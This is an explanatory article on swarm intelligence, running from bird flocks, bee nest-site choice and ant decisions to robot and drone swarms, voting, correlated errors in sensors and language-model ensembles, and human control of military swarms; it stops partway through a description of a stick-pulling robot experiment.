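# Swarm intelligence and distributed cognition: can a group of machines be smarter than its members, and who controls it?

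## Swarms and the claim that they are more intelligent than their members

A swarm is a group whose members act on local information and coordinate by interacting, with no member directing the whole. Ant colonies, fish schools and flocks of starlings are swarms, and since the 1980s engineers have tried to make groups of robots, and lately drones, work the same way. The study of such groups is called "swarm intelligence", which implies that the group has an intelligence its members lack. People who claim this sometimes add that the swarm thinks and will therefore be hard for people to control.

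A member is any single unit of the group, whether an insect, a robot or a software agent. When the member is a physical machine, such as a drone, engineers call it a platform. Members coordinate by following local rules, which are instructions that make a member's action depend only on what it senses or receives nearby.

A flock shows how simple such rules can be. In *The Rise of Intelligent Drone Swarms*, Theraulaz and Hattenberger (2026) name three tendencies in animals that move together: they align with others, keep some distance from them, and stay close enough to remain in the group. These can be pictured as rules about distance, where a bird veers away from neighbours that are too near, moves towards those that are too far off, and matches the heading of those in between. If a hawk approaches from the left, the few birds that see it turn right. Their neighbours turn to match them,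 and the turn spreads from neighbour to neighbour. The whole flock turns right, although most of the birds never saw the hawk, none gave an order, and none knows the flock's shape.

The same kind of rule works on machines. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, gave drones two rules from schooling fish, alignment and attraction, and let each drone respond only to the few neighbours that influence it most. Depending on the strengths of the two rules, a group of ten drones either stayed together loosely or flew as a tight, aligned school. At settings between these two states, a small disturbance produced a large response. When an intruder approached a group at these settings, the drones turned, spread out and soon realigned.

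### Coordination through marks

Members of a swarm can coordinate through the changes they make to their surroundings, without sensing one another. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for this mechanism in 1959, while trying to explain how termites build. *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) explains that each act of building alters the part of the structure that prompted it, and the altered structure prompts the next act, by the same worker or any other. To an onlooker, the colony may appear to be following a plan.

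A wasp building a paper nest feels the edge of the comb with her antennae before she adds a cell. She is much more likely to build in a corner where three walls already stand than to start a new row. Researchers have given rules of this sort to simulated wasps. Each one perceived only the twenty-six cells around it, and together they built nests that resemble those of a real genus. An ant that has found food lays a trail of pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, on her way home. Ants that follow the trail add to it, and a trail that too few ants use fades away.

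Robots have no ready counterpart to pheromone, because a flash of light or a beep is gone as soon as the robot stops sending it. In *Swarm Robotics*, the roboticist Şahin (2005) suggested that robots could scatter small electronic markers that store the information, or that some robots in a large swarm could stand still and act as marks for the rest. For drones, the mark can be purely digital. In *When drones learn from each other*, Dorigo and Heinrich (2026) imagine a swarm searching a partly collapsed building, where one drone has found a safe corridor. It can tell nearby drones, they can infer the discovery by watching it, or it can mark the corridor in a shared map or a pheromone-like field of data. With marks, the drone that leaves one and the drone that reads it need not be active at the same time. However, marks can become outdated and mislead the whole group.

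### Where the phrase came from

The electrical engineer Gerardo Beni explained the origin of the phrase "swarm intelligence" in the opening chapter of Şahin and Spears (2005), *Swarm Robotics*. In the 1980s Beni was interested in cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes state according to the states of its neighbours, and which can produce intricate patterns from simple rules. He and Jing Wang worked on an equivalent made of robots, which would move around, act out of step with one another and arrange themselves into patterns. They called these "cellular robots", but the name was dull, and Fukuda, a roboticist in Japan, was already using it. After they presented the idea at a conference in Italy, a colleague, Alex Meystel, said it needed a buzzword and happened to use the word "swarm", which Beni adopted.

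He also thought the word "swarm" was apt because insect swarms have no central controller or common clock, and their members are simple and nearly alike. A swarm has too many members for an analyst to follow each one, but far too few for the statistics that physicists apply to molecules.

In a 1989 paper, Beni and Wang defined an intelligent swarm as "a group of non-intelligent robots forming, as a group, an intelligent robot". They took the unpredictable production of order as the mark of intelligence. They had defined such a group but had not built one. About fifteen years later, Beni still called the swarm-intelligent robot a distant goal and added that it was already very difficult to get small groups of robots to do anything useful.

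By then the phrase had moved on. Biologists used it for insect societies, and programmers for optimisation algorithms, which search for a good route or schedule by imitating, for instance, the way ants reinforce a trail. Şahin observed that it had lost much of its original connection with robots, and that "swarm robotics" had come up to fill the gap. He worried that the new term would become a buzzword in its turn, which people would stick onto whatever they were already doing. So he defined it, as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple physical agents so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions with each other and with the environment. He added five criteria:

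1. The robots are autonomous and can act physically on the world. A network of fixed sensors does not qualify.
2. There are many of them, or the method at least aims to work for many. Şahin thought that most people would accept ten to twenty as a swarm.
3. They belong to a few groups of identical robots. Robot football teams mostly fail here, because someone outside the team assigns each player a role before the match.
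4. Each robot, on its own, is relatively incapable of the task or inefficient at it.
5. Each robot senses and communicates only locally. The designer may still load a common program onto all of them through a global channel, so long as the robots do not use that channel to coordinate.

Şahin offered these criteria to gauge how far the term applies to a given study, and warned against using them as a checklist. They do not require the group to think or to be hard to control. But the requirement that a lone robot be incapable or inefficient builds in part of the claim about intelligence. A system meets it if the task needs several robots, or if a group does the task better than one robot would. A system in which grouping brought no benefit would therefore hardly count as a swarm, which makes it less surprising that swarms outdo their members.

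Şahin defined a robot's incapacity relative to its task and set no limit on how sophisticated the robot may be. That matters more now than in 2005. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) still describes the members of a robot swarm as "typically simple", but it explores using foundation models to write the robots' control programs and improve their decisions. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI systems that include language models. If the members of a swarm become clever, it will be harder to show that some of the cleverness belongs to the group.

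The military adopted the word separately. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) traces the military interest largely to *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Arquilla and Ronfeldt drew on ants, bees and wolf packs, and on wars from antiquity onwards, to describe a tactic in which many small, dispersed units in contact with each other converge on a target from all sides, strike, scatter and regroup to strike again. They wanted the US Army to adopt it as a doctrine, "BattleSwarm". The units were made up of human soldiers, so the doctrine did not involve simple members becoming intelligent together. Like Beni's robots, though, the force would be decentralised, and resilient because no single member was indispensable.

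Robotic swarms developed over the same period. The US Air Force announced plans for a swarm of small loitering munitions in 1998 but dropped the project after a few years and several test flights. American efforts resumed in the mid-2010s with a Navy programme to fire swarming drones from a tube and an Air Force programme to release very small ones from fighter jets. By 2021, at least eleven states had announced military swarm programmes of their own. Critics argue that such swarms would undermine meaningful human control, which requires that people understand a system well enough to direct its use of force and that they answer for that use. The British Army also counts keeping humans in control among the trickiest problems in its current trials, according to *Strength in swarms*.

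### The claim today

In July 2026 *Europhysics News*, the magazine of the European Physical Society, published two articles on drone swarms by people who have worked on swarm intelligence for decades. Dorigo, who helped invent the ant-trail algorithms, and Heinrich argue that a swarm's intelligence lies partly in each drone, partly in the interactions between drones and partly in the collective dynamics that result. They conclude that a swarm can be "more capable than any of its members" even though nobody directs it from the centre.

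They say that their opening picture, of drones that map a disaster zone and divide up the work within minutes, is idealised, and that today's swarms cannot yet adapt so fluidly in the wild. They also say that more interaction does not always help. Drones that copy each other too little waste what any one of them discovers, while drones that copy too much settle quickly on a poor option, and a single wrong cue can spread to all of them. Theraulaz and Hattenberger, in the same issue, are more guarded. They report real flights in which drones behaved collectively, but write that drone swarms may "perhaps one day show forms of collective intelligence". On the same evidence, one pair treats collective intelligence as something a swarm can have now and the other treats it as a prospect, partly because they do not mean quite the same thing by it.

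### Four claims in one

Beni's chapter shows how easily the meanings run together. Within a few lines he writes that an intelligent swarm could be a universal mechanical computer, that it would as such be unpredictable, that swarms are more capable than single robots, and that they are for this and other reasons the more promising choice for defence. Someone who says that a swarm is more intelligent than its members may be making any of these claims:

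1. The group performs better than its members.
2. The group's abilities are emergent, which is to say, roughly, that they arise from the interactions and that no member has them.
3. The group is a cognitive system: it remembers, infers and decides, or in plain words it thinks.
4. The group is therefore harder to control.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A group can outperform its members without emergence or a group mind. Twelve people searching a field for a lost ring will usually find it sooner than one person would, even if they never communicate. "More capable than any of its members" compares the group with a single member, and almost any group that divides up a search will meet that standard. A much harder test is whether twelve drones that interact do better than the same twelve working apart, which matters more to someone who has paid for all twelve.

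A group can show emergent behaviour without gaining anything from it. Garnier and his co-authors describe an experiment in which ants could reach food over a bridge with two branches of equal length. At first the ants chose at random. By chance, a few more took one branch, their pheromone drew others, and eventually most of the traffic used that branch. Each branch came to dominate in about half of the trials. The colony had acquired a preference that no ant had at the start, but it did not shorten the trip. Emergent behaviour can also arise without thought. Siegel (2013), in *Swarm behaviour may not require intelligence*, points to videos by the Harvard mathematician Luca Giomi in which very simple vibrating robots, with neither processors nor sensors, swarm around an arena.

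The claim that a group can think is the most contested of the four. Garnier and colleagues hold that an insect society finds solutions which a single insect could not, and in the same paper they dismiss the old idea of a "spirit of the hive" that directs the workers. That still leaves open whether the colony as a whole, including its trails and nest, remembers and decides. Many people find this idea natural because a brain thinks although its cells do not, but the analogy settles little on its own. Werfel (2026), in *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence*, counts neural networks, robot swarms and insect colonies as forms of collective intelligence. But he also points out that units in a neural network typically keep the same neighbours, while two ants may meet only once, and that the two kinds of system compute and learn by fundamentally different mechanisms. A group that thinks can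 still be under someone's control. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins treated the team that navigates a ship as one cognitive system, and such a team takes orders from its captain.

Emergence by itself does not put a swarm beyond control. In the most careful argument for linking the two, Hälterlein says that a robot swarm that imitates a natural one inherits its risks along with its advantages, because the unpredictability and the adaptability have the same source. But a group can be hard to control without any emergence, as when one operator has to fly a hundred remote-controlled drones that do not interact. Emergent behaviour can also be easy to change. In the experiments of Verdoucq and colleagues, no drone contained a description of the loose swarm or the aligned school, but the experimenters could move the group from one to the other by changing how strongly the drones interacted. These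 were test flights with ten drones, and they do not show that an officer could do the same under fire with a jammed radio.

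## How a swarm reaches a decision that no member makes

It made no difference which branch of the bridge the ants chose, but a honeybee colony's choice of home can decide whether it survives the next winter. Colonies reproduce by splitting. In spring, several thousand workers leave the hive with their queen and hang in a cluster nearby while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a new home. The bees fill up with honey before they leave and do not forage again until they have a nest, so they cannot search indefinitely. The scouts also have to agree, because a swarm has trouble staying together in flight if its scouts are split between two sites.

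A scout that finds a hollow tree judges it by the volume of the cavity, the size of the entrance and the height above the ground. She flies back and performs a waggle dance on the cluster, a repeated movement that shows other bees where the site is. She dances longer and more vigorously for a better site. Bees that follow her dance may visit the site and dance for it too. Scouts lose interest over time, and sooner if the site is poor. A good site therefore gains supporters faster than a poor one and keeps them longer. When the number of scouts committed to one site reaches a threshold called the quorum, they make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight, and the swarm leaves.

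Most of the bees never see any of the sites, and most of the others see only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The bees' dances and their fading interest in each site explain how such a group can favour the better of two unequal sites, but not what happens when two sites are equally good and each has committed supporters.

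### The stop signal

A honeybee swarm chooses a nest site partly through a signal that scouts use against each other. A bee follows a dancer for a few turns, then head-butts her and gives a short vibration. One stop signal rarely has a visible effect, but a dancer that receives several is likely to stop dancing. Biologists already knew that foragers that have met danger at a food source use the signal on nestmates dancing for that source. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) asked whether house-hunting scouts use it too.

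The team first filmed 40 dancers at close range on two swarms. Twenty-three of them received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing on average 36 seconds after the signals began. On three more swarms, the team recorded 525 signals in 109 dances, most of them near the end of a dance. Long dances had not received many signals by their midpoint, which is evidence against the possibility that signals and endings both simply become more likely as a dance goes on.

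For the main experiment, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the rival box and 24 from scouts of their own. Once the piping had started, they received 185 from rivals and 210 from bees of the same colour, about what would be expected from the numbers of marked scouts. At that stage the signals suppress dancing in general, which helps ensure that the scouts are on the cluster when it takes off. In two further swarms that were offered only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes.

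This is good evidence that scouts aim the stop signal at their rivals, a pattern called cross-inhibition, although the main comparison involved only two swarms. Nobody knows how a scout recognises a rival. She may read the location from the dance or notice a smell, but she probably does not rely on the paint, since scouts on the unpainted swarms also gave stop signals. Seeley and colleagues did not block the signals to see whether a swarm would get stuck, and they relied on a mathematical model for the claim that cross-inhibition resolves ties.

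### Two equal sites

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed that model in detail. Without its terms for random noise, it reads:

```
dA/dt = γ_A·U − α_A·A + ρ_A·A·U − σ·A·B
dB/dt = γ_B·U − α_B·B + ρ_B·B·U − σ·A·B
U = 1 − A − B
```

A and B are the shares of scouts committed to each site, and U is the share committed to neither. The left-hand sides are the rates at which A and B change. γ (gamma) is the rate at which uncommitted scouts discover a site for themselves, α (alpha) is the rate at which committed scouts abandon it, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which they recruit others. Recruitment requires a committed bee and an uncommitted one, so its term multiplies A or B by U. The last term is the stop signal, with strength σ (sigma), which makes the dancer that receives it uncommitted again. It requires one bee committed to each site,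 so its term multiplies A by B. Pais and colleagues set discovery and recruitment equal to v, the value of a site, and abandonment equal to 1/v. These settings are assumptions, and v has no physical unit.

Take 100 scouts and two equal sites with v = 5, and let σ also be 5. Suppose that chance has given site A 44 scouts and site B 42, which leaves 14 uncommitted. Per unit of time, discovery brings each site 5 × 14 = 70 scouts, and stop signals cost each site 5 × 44 × 42 / 100 = 92.4. These two flows are the same for both camps and leave the gap between them unchanged. Recruitment brings A 30.8 scouts and B 29.4, while abandonment costs A 8.8 and B 8.4. The lead of two scouts is therefore growing at a rate of one scout per unit of time, and it grows faster as it gets larger:

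| Time | Scouts for A | Scouts for B | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| 5 | 55 | 31 | 13 |
| 8 | 81 | 11 | 8 |
| Final state | 92 | 4 | 4 |

(Figures are rounded.) If the two extra scouts had been on B's side at the start, B would have won.

With a weaker stop signal, σ = 0.5, the same start ends in deadlock. The uncommitted pool shrinks to about 3 scouts, so few that each camp loses more bees through abandonment than it gains through recruitment. The lead shrinks, and the swarm settles with about 48.5 scouts on each side. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the lead grows only while the uncommitted share is larger than 1/v², here 4%. Stop signals break the tie indirectly, because they keep returning bees to the pool, where the larger camp can recruit more of them.

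If scouts stopped every dancer they met, instead of only those advertising other sites, the larger camp would lose more dancers than the smaller one and the gap between them would close. When Seeley and colleagues modelled this case, the swarm stayed deadlocked however strong the signal was.

For two equal sites with v above 1, the tie breaks once σ exceeds 4v³/(v² − 1)². This threshold is about 0.87 at v = 5 and 8.6 at v = 1.5, so a swarm with σ = 5 that has found two sites of quality 1.5 stays tied, with about 32 scouts on each and 36 uncommitted. Pais and colleagues argue that waiting is often the best policy when a swarm knows only two poor sites, because the uncommitted scouts can keep searching. In their simulations, the tie lasted until a third, better site turned up, and the swarm then chose it. This agrees with experiments in which real swarms picked one good site over four mediocre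 ones. If nothing better appears, a swarm could gradually strengthen its stop signals until it commits to one of the poor sites before its honey runs out, though nobody has shown that real swarms do this.

Stronger inhibition raises the smallest difference in value that the modelled swarm can reliably detect, and beyond a certain strength the swarm can end up at the worse of two unequal sites. The smallest detectable difference also grows roughly in proportion to the average value of the sites. People show the same pattern, known as Weber's law. For example, they can tell one kilogram from two more easily than twenty from twenty-one.

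### Choosing without comparing

In the model, each bee responds to one site at a time and to the bees she meets, and none of these terms describes a scout comparing two sites. The comparison happens through competition between the groups of bees supporting each site. The most thorough experiments on whether real insects also choose without individually comparing sites use the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*.

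When its nest breaks open, a rock ant colony sends out scouts, and a scout that accepts a new nest leads others there one at a time. Once enough ants are in the new nest, the scouts switch to carrying the rest of the colony, which is much faster. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) proposes that each ant has a fixed standard of her own. If a nest seems to meet it, she commits and recruits. If not, she leaves, forgets the nest and goes on searching. This rule could explain why ants that visit both a good and a poor nest usually recruit to the good one, which biologists had taken as a sign that the ants compared them.

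One simulation modelled ants that had varied standards and misjudged nests slightly at random. On an average visit, an ant accepted the good nest with a probability of 0.76 and the poor one with a probability of 0.24. The simulated ants had no memory of earlier nests, yet 98% of those that visited both went on to recruit to the good one, compared with 92% in the real colonies. Ants could therefore appear to compare nests when they had only rejected the poor one and then happened to find the good one. The nest qualities and the ants' standards in the model were invented, so the match shows only that the pattern can arise without comparison.

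The team then tested directly whether individual ants compare nests. They glued radio tags to 752 ants in six colonies and gave each colony one good nest and two poor ones. An ant that remembers and compares nests should tend to return to the good one after visiting it and then a poor one. Only 20 ants visited the nests in that order. Eleven next returned to the good nest and nine went to the other poor one, which is no different from chance. With only 20 ants, though, the test could easily have missed a modest preference.

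Three years later Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, made comparison impossible. They fitted two new nests with automatic doors that read each ant's tag, so an ant that had entered one nest could not enter the other until the colony had reached its quorum. They tested six colonies both this way and in a control in which both doors opened to every ant. With restricted access, four colonies chose the good nest and two split between the nests. In the control, three chose the good nest and three split. The median time to a decision was 38 minutes in both cases.

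So a colony can choose well when no ant has seen both options. The experiment is weaker evidence that comparison plays no part in ordinary moves, because only 13 of the 115 active control ants visited both nests and so had the chance to compare them. An earlier, similar test on honeybees removed the scouts that visited both of two boxes, about 18% of all scouts, and the swarms decided as promptly as before. But those boxes were equally good, so comparing them would have helped little.

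Lone workers of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a species related to rock ants, can compare two nests when they are very close together. Robinson and her co-authors could not rule out that rock ants compare each new nest with their memory of the last one, because a model with that ability gave almost the same results as the threshold rule. These findings don't show whether a colony chooses better than a lone ant that compares nests.

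A threshold rule requires the group's members to have different standards. Hasegawa, Mizumoto and colleagues (2017), in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, simulated groups whose members could answer only yes or no to the option in front of them. The option with the most yeses won. If every member has the same standard, two nests that both exceed it get the same number of yeses, and the group cannot rank them. Varied standards let the group tell them apart, because the better nest meets more of them. With enough variation, the groups picked the best of ten options in more than 80% of runs.

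Counting yes votes goes wrong when some options get more visitors than others. A nest approved by all ten of its visitors loses to one approved by twenty out of a hundred. In such cases the groups sometimes did better with a quorum, choosing whichever option first reached a set number of yes votes. Bees and ants both decide by quorum, and their scouts spread unevenly over the sites.

### Bees and neurons

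Researchers have long compared this process to a brain making a decision, and Passino, Seeley and Visscher developed the parallel in *Swarm cognition in honey bees* (2008). In a standard model of simple visual choices in primates, separate populations of neurons gather noisy evidence for each alternative. Each population's activity leaks away unless new evidence sustains it, and each inhibits the others in proportion to its own activity. The first to reach a threshold determines the choice. Scouts correspond to neurons, their fading interest to the leak, and the quorum to the threshold. Biologists had not yet found inhibition in house-hunting swarms, so Seeley's team looked for it and found it in the stop signal, one of the few successful predictions to come from an analogy between swarms and brains.

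The likeness is between two sets of equations, and even these differ in some ways. Many models of neural choice, including the classic drift-diffusion model, add up only the difference in evidence between two options. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* points out that such a model ignores how good the options are in absolute terms, so it treats two excellent sites the same as two poor ones. The bee model takes absolute quality into account, so it can wait when both sites are poor. However, the drift-diffusion model makes the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy, and Pais and colleagues found evidence that the bee model, with the settings they studied, does not.

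Scouts also differ from neurons. The two camps of scouts draw on one pool of bees, so a scout that has danced for one tree can later dance for another, whereas each population in the neural models stands for one alternative throughout. Hasegawa and colleagues treat a neuron as a unit that can only fire or stay silent, but a bee uses her own brain to match her dance to the quality of the site. The bee model also assumes that any scout is equally likely to meet any other. That simplification would be hard to defend for neurons, which have lasting neighbours.

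### Robots that choose

Engineers have tried to apply the model to machines because it needs no central controller and requires little of each member. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (2015) restates the four processes as general rules for artificial agents. An uncommitted robot can discover an option for itself or be recruited by a committed robot. A committed robot can abandon its option, and if it receives a stop signal from a robot committed to a different option, it stops recruiting and becomes uncommitted again. The designer decides how the rate of each process should depend on the quality of an option. A robot then needs to estimate the quality of the option it has found and exchange short messages with nearby robots. It doesn't need a list of the options or a count of the votes.

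Robots often have more than two options, and Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016) showed in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* that with the settings of Pais and colleagues, a swarm cannot break a tie among three or more equally good ones. They made the main control the ratio of signalling (recruiting and stopping others) to individual activity (discovering and abandoning sites), instead of the strength of the stop signal. For three equal sites with v = 5, the modelled swarm stayed deadlocked at a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 3 it either stayed deadlocked or decided, depending on chance, and at 10 it always decided. The ratio that guarantees a decision rises with the square of the number of options, so a swarm that considers too many equally good sites at once may never choose. Setting the ratio very high does not solve the problem, because the team found that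 the best ratio for breaking ties conflicts with the best ratio for finding one superior site among inferior ones. They suggest that members could change how much they signal as the decision proceeds.

The other difficulty is that robots do not mix freely, as the equations assume bees do. A robot at the edge of the group may hear from only two others for the whole mission. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a version of the model for fixed networks. Each agent's opinion is a number that is positive if the agent favours A, negative if it favours B and zero if it is undecided. Its neighbours' opinions push this number up or down, while a kind of inertia pulls it back towards zero. Gray and colleagues proved that if no agent has outside information, and messages can get from any agent to any other, directly or through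 intermediaries, the outcome depends on the ratio of social influence to inertia. Up to a ratio of 1, the group stays undecided. Just above 1, indecision becomes unstable, and the group almost always moves to agreement on A or on B. The paper also gives the agents a rule for raising the ratio by themselves until they agree.

Their result shows, as the bee equations do not, that the effect of an agent's outside information depends on the agent's position in the network. Near the tipping point, an agent has more effect on the outcome if it influences others that are themselves influential. A robot with a bad sensor can therefore do more damage in a central position than at the edge, and someone who wanted to sway the swarm would know to tamper with a central robot.

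Roboticists have since tried cross-inhibition in robot swarms. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) builds on earlier work, including a 2022 conference paper on robots that use cross-inhibition to break deadlocks when they judge their surroundings together, and a 2019 paper on varying the inhibition over time to make decisions more accurate. Such trials are necessary because the equations treat the group as infinitely large and ignore lost messages, collisions and flat batteries. A designer can use the equations to work out which rates would break a tie, but needs experiments to find out how often fifty real robots pick the right option and how many minutes they take.

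## Swarms and machines that merely work in parallel

A honeybee swarm's choice of nest depends on its scouts recruiting and stopping one another. Many groups of machines that engineers and armies call swarms may lack this kind of interaction. If a hundred drones each photograph their own square of a map, they are only working in parallel. They finish far sooner than one drone would, but each does exactly what it would do if the others had stayed on the ground.

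A precise definition of when a whole is just the sum of its parts helps distinguish these groups from those in which interaction matters.

### When a whole is the sum of its parts

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gave four conditions in *Aggregativity* (1997) that a property must meet to be aggregative. An aggregative property, such as the weight of a heap of sand, is a sum or average over the parts and does not depend on their arrangement.

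1. **Swapping.** The property stays the same if parts trade places, or if similar parts from elsewhere replace them.
2. **Size.** Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind. Half a heap of sand still has a weight.
3. **Regrouping.** Dividing the whole into smaller groups and putting these together again makes no difference.
4. **No cooperation or inhibition.** No part increases or reduces what another contributes.

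The conditions apply to one property at a time. A drone swarm's total weight is aggregative no matter how well the drones coordinate, so the property to test is the one people admire the swarm for.

The total area that the hundred drones search is aggregative. Suppose each drone covers half a square kilometre in an hour, so the group covers 50. The total stays at 50 if two drones of the same model trade squares, or if the hundred drones work as four groups of 25. One more drone with a square of its own adds half a square kilometre. No drone flies faster or slower because of what another one does. The area searched would stop being aggregative if the drones crowded a single radio channel and had to wait for each other to send their pictures, or if their squares overlapped, because ground that two drones photograph counts only once.

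A majority vote is less simple. If nine sensors each report whether a passing vehicle is a tank and the majority decides, equally accurate sensors can trade places without affecting how often the verdict is right. Seven or eleven sensors would still produce a verdict. But grouping the sensors differently can reverse the verdict. If four of the nine vote yes, the verdict is no. If the same sensors are divided into three groups of three, and each group sends only its own majority to a final vote, the verdict is yes whenever two of the groups contain two yes votes each.

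The condition about cooperation and inhibition is harder to judge. No sensor affects what another reports, but the effect of each vote on the verdict depends on the other votes. The ninth sensor decides the verdict if the other eight are split four to four, but changes nothing if they are split six to two. Wimsatt meant this condition to capture linearity, and in that sense the verdict fails it. The number of yes votes is a plain sum that meets all four conditions, so the failure comes from the rule that turns this number into a yes or a no.

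### Three receivers and one transmitter

Radio engineers can find a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers. A single receiver with a simple aerial can't determine the transmitter's direction, and it can't determine the distance either, because it can record when the signal arrived but not when it left.

Suppose receiver B is 3 km east of receiver A, and receiver C is 4 km north of A. A transmitter is 5 km from A, 4 km from B and 3 km from C. A radio signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so it reaches C first, B 3.3 microseconds later, and A 3.3 microseconds after that. The delay between B and A means that the transmitter is 1 km closer to B than to A, so it must lie on a particular curve, one branch of a hyperbola. The delay between C and B gives a second curve. The two curves cross at only one point, which is the transmitter's location.

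The ability to fix this position fails Wimsatt's conditions more thoroughly than the vote does:

- Identical receivers can trade places without changing the fix, but other rearrangements can ruin it. If all three stand in a straight line, a transmitter on one side of the line produces the same delays as one at the mirror-image point on the other side.
- Without C, the group can say only that the transmitter is somewhere on a curve. Without B and C it can say nothing about the position, so a change in size changes the kind of result.
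- If A and B report their curve as one group and C reports as another, the two reports do not add up to a position, because C has nothing to compare its arrival time with.
- Each arrival time is useful only in combination with the others. Information theorists call this synergy.

Three receivers can together locate a radio transmitter from the arrival times of its signal, though none of them could locate it even roughly from its own arrival time. They are not a swarm, because each can send its arrival time to a central computer without reacting to the others. Their clocks must agree closely, since an error of one microsecond shifts the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres.

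The voting sensors are not a swarm either, which shows a limit of Wimsatt's test. When a property fails his conditions, the result depends on how the members' contributions are combined, but a computer on the ground may do the combining. A pass is more informative, because if the property that impresses people about a swarm turns out to be aggregative, interaction between the members added nothing to it.

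### Votes and shared mistakes

Voting can make a group far more accurate than its members without any interaction among them. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785, in a result now known as the jury theorem. Suppose that *n* members answer a question with two possible answers, that each is right with probability *p*, and that they err independently. For an odd number of members, the probability that the majority is right is:

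```
P(n) = sum over k from (n+1)/2 to n of  C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)
```

Here *k* is the number of members who are right, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose them. With three members who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such members, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

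The gain comes from mistakes that cancel out, so it shrinks when members make the same mistakes. If the 101 members are cameras running the same recognition program, and that program mistakes a certain tractor for a tank, all 101 will vote that it is a tank.

Partly shared errors also limit the gain. Suppose *n* sensors each estimate a distance with error variance s², and the correlation between any two sensors' errors is ρ (rho), where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The error of their average then has variance s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Adding sensors shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.25, the average of a hundred sensors is about as accurate as the average of four independent ones, and a million sensors would not do better than four.

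Adding members can even make a group's decisions less accurate. Albert Kao and Iain Couzin showed this in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014), using models in which animals vote based on two cues. The animals perceive the first cue independently, so their errors about it are unrelated. The second cue looks the same to all of them, so when it misleads one animal, it misleads every animal that relies on it.

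Suppose, for illustration, that each member follows the shared cue half of the time and an independent cue otherwise, and that the shared cue is right in 60% of cases and the independent one in 80%. When the shared cue is right, each member has a 90% chance of being right. When it is wrong, a member can be right only by following the independent cue, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Since this is below one half, the jury theorem works in reverse, and the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be wrong.

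| Group size | Majority right when the shared cue is right | Majority right when the shared cue is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 72% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 25% | 70% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 61% |

Three is the best size here, and a group of 101 does worse than a single member. In a small group, followers of the shared cue are often in the minority by chance, and the group can then follow the independent cue. In a very large group this almost never happens, so the group is about as accurate as the shared cue. Kao and Couzin found that accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments they modelled. Their result is theoretical and holds only if members don't learn to distrust the shared cue.

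The question has become practical for language models, because it is easy to ask one model the same thing many times and average its answers. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tried this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 960 prompts on eight estimation tasks. Five tasks were rough estimates of large quantities, and three came from financial records with the identifying details removed. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced the error, and so did combining answers from the three models. The largest reduction in average percentage error was 37 percentage points.

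This shows that a good part of the error varied from one run to the next, because averaging repeated runs can't remove any other kind. If training has given a model a false belief about, say, the number of piano tuners in a city, that belief will affect every run, and the average will settle on the wrong number. Adding different models helps only to the extent that their false beliefs differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

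Brenne and Meske call their collections of answers "LLM swarms" (LLM means large language model) and describe the pooling of independent estimates as the core mechanism of swarm intelligence. If a swarm is defined by interaction, that description is wrong, because the runs never see each other's answers. They would probably lose some of their independence if they did. House-hunting bees interact but keep some independence, because a scout that follows a dance inspects the site herself before she advertises it.

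### What happens when the group grows

An engineer can measure how the output of a group of real machines changes with its size. Output scales linearly if doubling the group doubles its output, as it does for the hundred drones with their separate squares. It scales sublinearly if doubling the group less than doubles its output, which happens when robots get in each other's way or there is not enough work for all of them. It scales superlinearly if doubling the group more than doubles its output, so that each member achieves more on average in the larger group.

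*Collaboration Through the Exploitation of Local Interactions in Autonomous Collective Robotics* (Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues, 2001) describes a stick-pulling experiment that produced both superlinear and sublinear scaling. Small wheeled robots roamed an arena where sticks stood in holes. A robot could lift a stick only partway, and then had to hold it until another arrived to pull it out. If no help came within a set time, the robot let go and moved on.

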